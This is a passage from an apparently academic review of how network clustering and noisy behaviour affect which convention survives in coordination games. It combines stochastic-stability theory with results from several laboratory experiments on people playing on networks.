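If everyone has the same number of neighbours, clustering has almost no influence on which of two conventions survives under uniform mutations. With an even number of neighbours, only R survives, by Peski's condition. With five neighbours each, only R survives if q is below 2/5. If q is between 2/5 and 1/2, every player follows the majority of their neighbours, so exchanging the labels P and R leaves the process unchanged and neither convention has an advantage. This holds both in the groups of five, where C is 0.6, and in a random network where C is close to zero. The only open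 cases are those in which q falls exactly on the bound and players can face ties.

If players have different numbers of neighbours, extra links can change the limit. The table compares the star with two networks that give each outer player a second neighbour. One adds a second centre linked to all the outer players but not to the first centre. The other keeps the single centre and links the outer players in five pairs. All three networks have ten outer players and use the running game.

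| Network | C | Fewest mutations to leave P | Fewest mutations to leave R | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0 | 1 | 1 | P and R |
| Two centres | 0 | 1 | 2 | R |
| Outer players linked in pairs | 0.92 | 1 | 5 | R |

Linking the outer players in pairs creates triangles and removes P from the limit, but adding a second centre also removes P and creates no triangles. In both networks, as in the square of four players, an outer player's best response is R if at least one neighbour plays R, and P only if both neighbours play P. The triangles make R harder to leave, because each pair can keep playing R after the centre has switched to P. But R is the only convention in the limit once the outer players have a second neighbour, whether or not their neighbours are linked to each other.

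## Laboratory experiments with people on networks

The effect of clustering on real populations depends on how people revise their choices, because best response, imitation and joint decisions can lead the same network to different conventions. Antonioni and colleagues studied this effect with the running game. In each of four sessions, 20 people played 30 periods on each of two clustered and two random networks. Everyone had five neighbours in both types of network, but the clustered ones were made up of four groups of five (C = 0.6, compared with 0.15 for the random ones).

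All 20 people chose at the same time. Each then saw their own payoff and how many of their neighbours had chosen each action, but not what those neighbours had earned, so nobody could copy the most successful neighbour. The researchers called the actions "square" and "circle" to avoid hinting that one was better.

### What best response predicted

The researchers first simulated best response on both networks and used the results to choose payoffs for which the networks should differ clearly.

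| Network | Share starting on P | Outcome without errors | Outcome with a 10 per cent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of five | 50% | All on R in 90% of runs; otherwise one group keeps P | All on R |
| Groups of five | 80% | Mixed in 96% of runs, all on P in 4% | All on R |
| Random | 50% | All on R | All on R |
| Random | 80% | All on P in 92% of runs, otherwise mixed | All on R |

Errors broke up the mixed states in which different groups kept different actions, and R then took over on both networks.

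The figure of 92 per cent for the random network is doubtful. Later in the same paper, the researchers report that most simulated random networks ended on R when 85 per cent of players started on P. These results cannot both be right, because under best response, starting with more P players never makes P less likely to win. A calculation also suggests that 92 per cent is too high. If four of 20 people start on R at random positions and everyone revises at once, an average of about five play R in the next period. So it is unclear which network the error-free simulations favoured, though both accounts predict a large difference between the two networks.

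### What people did

About 85 per cent of people chose P in the first period, and soon nearly everyone did. People chose P slightly more often on the random networks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Clustering did have some effect. In two of the eight clustered networks, at least one group settled on P and at least one on R. In four others, every group settled on P, and in the remaining two, some groups settled on P while others kept changing. In the last period, all five members chose P in 24 of the 32 groups.

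Because people in the same session influence each other, the 80 participants formed only four independent populations and provide less evidence than 80 independent people would. With so few populations, the researchers could not fully account for this influence in their statistics. The experiment makes a large effect of clustering on P unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one.

Many people started on P even though R is the safer choice. One measure of P's appeal is the highest probability of the other person playing R at which P is still a best response. In the running game this probability is one third, the same as the threshold q. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) describes a model of step-by-step reasoning, with costs and benefits, that can lead people to P even in some games where this probability is below one half.

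### Why R did not spread

Under strict best response, the probability of choosing P should jump from 0 to 1 between three and four P neighbours. Antonioni and colleagues found a jump of only about seven to nine percentage points. People became gradually more likely to choose P as more of their neighbours chose it, even when R was still the best response. They also tended to repeat their own last choice.

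The estimates imply that someone who had just played P and saw two neighbours on R would play P again about 86 per cent of the time, although R was the best response. Someone who had just played R and saw four neighbours on P would switch to P only about 44 per cent of the time. This persistence may reflect habit or some people's preference for one action.

Because P players with two R neighbours usually stayed on P, a small cluster of R players was much less likely to grow than under best response.

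When the researchers replaced best response in their simulations with the response pattern they had observed in the experiment, the predicted difference between the networks disappeared. Because they had estimated the pattern from the same experiment, the simulations' agreement with the results is not an independent test. It does show that how people responded to their neighbours is enough to explain why clustering made so little difference.

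### Small worlds, rings and closed groups

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks* (Cassar, 2007), people tended to coordinate on P on all the networks tested, but they chose it significantly more often on small-world networks than on rings or random networks. According to Antonioni and colleagues, each network had 18 people with four neighbours on average, and the game was equivalent to theirs.

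Cassar suggested that the combination of high clustering and short paths might explain the result. Clustering alone cannot explain it, because a ring where everyone has four neighbours already has a clustering coefficient of 0.5, and rewiring usually lowers it.

Antonioni and colleagues think the differences between Cassar's networks are small and doubt that they are significant. Cassar ran the coordination game only ten times across the three types of network, and choices within a run are not independent. They also cite *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (2011), in which Suri and Watts question the statistics in Cassar's prisoner's dilemma experiment. In Suri and Watts' own experiment, 24 people contributed to public goods on five networks, ranging from separate groups to a random network. The network had no significant effect on average contributions,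 though a public goods game poses a different problem from choosing between two conventions.

Experiments with rings more consistently suggest that who meets whom affects the outcome. Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) found that people on a ring with two neighbours each were less likely to reach P than people in a population where everyone met everyone. In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (2002), the same three economists again found that people coordinated on P less on rings than in closed groups. Buskens and Snijders report that the rings had 8 or 16 people and the closed groups had 3.

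Group size, rather than clustering, can explain why P does better in a closed group of three (C = 1) than in a larger ring with two neighbours each (C = 0). In both cases a player has two neighbours, and one R neighbour is enough to make R the best response. But the larger ring is more likely to contain someone who plays R. If 85 per cent of people start on P, nobody starts on R in 61 per cent of groups of three but in only 27 per cent of rings of eight. An R player in a closed group of three can also affect only two other people.

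*Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* provides a better comparison, between a ring and a grid with the same number of neighbours. People coordinated on P less often on the grid than on the ring, although both groups received the same instructions. When everyone has four neighbours, only the ring is clustered. Best response gives little reason to expect this result, since in the running game a small block of R players grows on that ring but stays the same size on the grid. In the same study, the number of neighbours on a ring had no long-run effect on people's choices.

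My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (1999) compared rings of eight people, each with two neighbours, with populations in which everyone met everyone. As Antonioni and colleagues describe the results, most people began with P in both settings. When everyone met everyone, populations usually stayed with the convention favoured by their starting choices. On the rings, R won more often, especially when the payoffs made P riskier, but P still often lasted.

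These researchers also found that people in the fully mixed populations behaved, on average, like best responders, while imitation explained choices on the ring better. This may be one reason P survived on the rings, since imitators can spread P where best responders would spread R.

In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games* (2013), Frey, Corten and Buskens studied networks of six people. Groups new to the game reached P about equally often on every network, and experienced groups coordinated on P. Buskens and Snijders point out that experienced players reached P so quickly that there was little chance of detecting an effect of the network. In most runs, people could see what everyone in the network had chosen, so their information was less local than the theory assumes.

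In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2019) varied clustering in networks of eight people with four neighbours each. Their game added a third action to P and R. If both people chose it, each earned 100, more than the 90 for matching on P, but anyone who expected the other to choose it could earn 110 by playing P or R instead.

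Without communication, people in the clustered network seemed slightly more willing to cooperate by choosing the third action. When they could chat freely, cooperation rose above 90 per cent and was higher in the network without clustering. Charness and colleagues attribute this difference to messages taking longer to reach everyone in a clustered network, where a person's contacts often pass a message to people who have already heard it.

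This experiment measured cooperation, which is never a best response, so it provides little direct evidence about P and R. The researchers also moved people to new positions in every period, so neighbours could not develop a local convention.

### People who prefer different conventions

In other experiments, people preferred different conventions. Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, divided 240 people into 12 sessions of 20. Half of the people in each session earned ten points for each match on blue and eight for each match on yellow, and the other half earned the reverse. Neither action is P in this game, because no convention is best for everyone.

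In each session, participants played 20 rounds on a clustered network, a random network and a centralized network, in which a few people were very well connected. The researchers measured disagreement by multiplying the share choosing blue by the share choosing yellow. In the last five rounds, this product averaged 0.183 on the clustered network, equivalent to a split of about 76 to 24. It averaged 0.116 on the random network, or about 87 to 13, and 0.024 on the centralized network, or about 98 to 2.

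More disagreement therefore remained in the clustered networks than in the random ones, as earlier simulations had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.101). Six of the 12 random networks had not settled when the experiment ended. Broere and colleagues expected these to become more uniform with more time, which would have widened the difference, but the experiment was too short to test this.

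Small groups can also hold out when everyone wants the same outcome but people have different information. In *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) gave people unreliable clues about which action was correct and let them share information only locally. When the clues were unevenly distributed, agreement on the correct action fell in larger networks with fewer local links, because small groups kept believing the wrong action was correct.

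### Rare deviations that change a whole group

In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing (2020) tested whether a few mistakes can move a whole population. They placed 20 people on a ring with four neighbours each for 150 rounds. People who earned a bonus for choosing red alternated with people who earned one for choosing blue, and everyone also earned one point for each neighbour who chose the same colour.

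Suppose everyone starts on their own colour and the bonus is one point. Each person has two neighbours on each colour, so they earn three points by keeping their colour and two by switching. Without mistakes, nobody changes. But if two neighbouring blue players switch to red by mistake, the next blue player on each side has three red neighbours and one blue. These players now earn three points with red and two with blue, so they switch as well, and red can spread around the ring. If the bonus is three points, the same two mistakes have no lasting effect.

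The results matched this prediction. All three groups with the smaller bonus soon agreed on one colour, while all three with the larger bonus kept using both colours. About 96 per cent of choices in the experiments were best responses, so a model without mistakes described individuals well. However, it predicted the wrong outcome for groups with the smaller bonus.

In a second experiment, Mäs and Helbing linked people only to those who preferred the other colour, which removed all triangles. If everyone starts on their favourite colour, best response makes them all switch every round, so linked people never match. With the smaller bonus, random mistakes should not stop this within 150 rounds. Yet all three groups quickly agreed on one colour, because people noticed the pattern and stopped following best response.

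### Are mistakes random?

Mäs and Helbing's data fit logit noise, under which people make a mistake less often the more points it loses them. Their estimate implies that people make a mistake that loses one point about 18 per cent of the time and one that loses three points about 1 per cent of the time. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2015), Mäs and Nax analysed the same experiments in more detail. They also found that mistakes were less frequent when they lost more points, and that some people made more mistakes than others. They found little sign that mistakes clustered over time or among neighbours.

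In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) ran 12 sessions in which 20 people played for 200 periods, each interacting with all the others. Group A preferred a convention based on action a, and group B preferred one based on action b. People chose the best response more than 92 per cent of the time, but their deviations were neither uniform nor consistent with logit noise.

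The table gives the percentage of choices that were deviations, depending on whether a person's best response was their own group's favourite action.

| Game | Group A, favourite is best | Group A, other action is best | Group B, favourite is best | Group B, other action is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 20.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 78.6 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 12.6 | 1.5 | 34.8 |

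In every game, people deviated more often when this meant choosing their favourite. The figure of 78.6 per cent is probably based on few choices, since populations in that game settled on group A's preferred convention. After deviating, people did so again in the next period about half the time, compared with 3 to 4 per cent of the time after a best response. Some people later said they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current convention.

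A convention is easier to upset when the same person deviates several times in a row, because others have time to join in. In Lim and Neary's sessions, the population moved from one convention's basin of attraction to another's between five and 27 times. But deviations became less frequent over time, so early behaviour may overstate how unstable a convention will be later.

The two sets of experiments differed in what participants knew. Mäs and Helbing's participants saw only their neighbours' choices and did not know what others wanted. Lim and Neary's participants knew both groups' payoffs and how many people had chosen each action, so they had more reason to deviate as a signal.

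Lim and Neary argue that their experiment could better detect the effect of payoffs because it had 80 payoff levels, while half of the earlier treatments had six. They found that people deviated less when the best response paid more, but that the payoff from deviating made no difference. The first finding was clear in only one of the three games. The two effects are hard to separate because each additional person who chooses an action raises its payoff and lowers the other action's payoff by fixed amounts.

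These results bear on Bergin and Lipman's objection that which convention survives can depend on the choice of mutation rates. In the running game, R is favoured when the probability of a mistake depends on the payoff lost. But if people deviate mainly towards the convention they want, as they did in Lim and Neary's experiment, they will leave R more often than P, which favours P. Frey and colleagues likewise concluded that people's reactions to deviations cast doubt on whether noise favours R.

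Mistakes may also have more than one source. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (2021), Frydman and Nunnari estimated that small errors in judging payoffs cause about half of the noise in people's strategic choices. Such errors are most likely to change a choice when the two actions pay nearly the same, so mistakes with small losses would be more common than mistakes with large ones. People who deviate on purpose may accept a larger loss.

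### Testing theories of rare mutations

People in these experiments deviated too often for the results to represent the limit in which the mutation rate approaches zero. When 20 people each deviate 4 per cent of the time, the group averages 0.8 deviations per round.

This does allow a test of best response with realistic noise. If a group of five starts on P in Antonioni and colleagues' clustered network and everyone revises at once, two mistakes in the same period are enough to turn the group to R. If people make independent mistakes 4 per cent of the time, about 35 per cent of groups, or 11 of the 32, should turn to R within 30 periods. In the experiment, only four groups ended with fewer than four members on P, even though about 15 per cent of people had started on R. People therefore left P less often than this model predicts, either because they did not follow best response closely or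 because they made fewer mistakes under P.

With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, only about 3 per cent of groups would switch to R in the same time. We therefore cannot learn from an experiment of this length whether P would survive rare mistakes for years.

The rings of eight are a stronger test because each person has only two neighbours, so a single mistake can start the change to R. At a mistake rate of 4 per cent, someone in the ring makes a mistake about once every three periods. P still often lasted in the experiment by My and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with best response and independent mistakes but fits their evidence that people on the rings imitated others.

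People strongly preferred P at the start of these experiments, so few groups settled on R, and there is also little evidence about how long that convention would last. Suri and Watts added artificial players with fixed choices to their public goods networks. Researchers could use similar players to establish R at the start of a coordination game, then remove them and measure how often people switch to P on networks with different levels of clustering.
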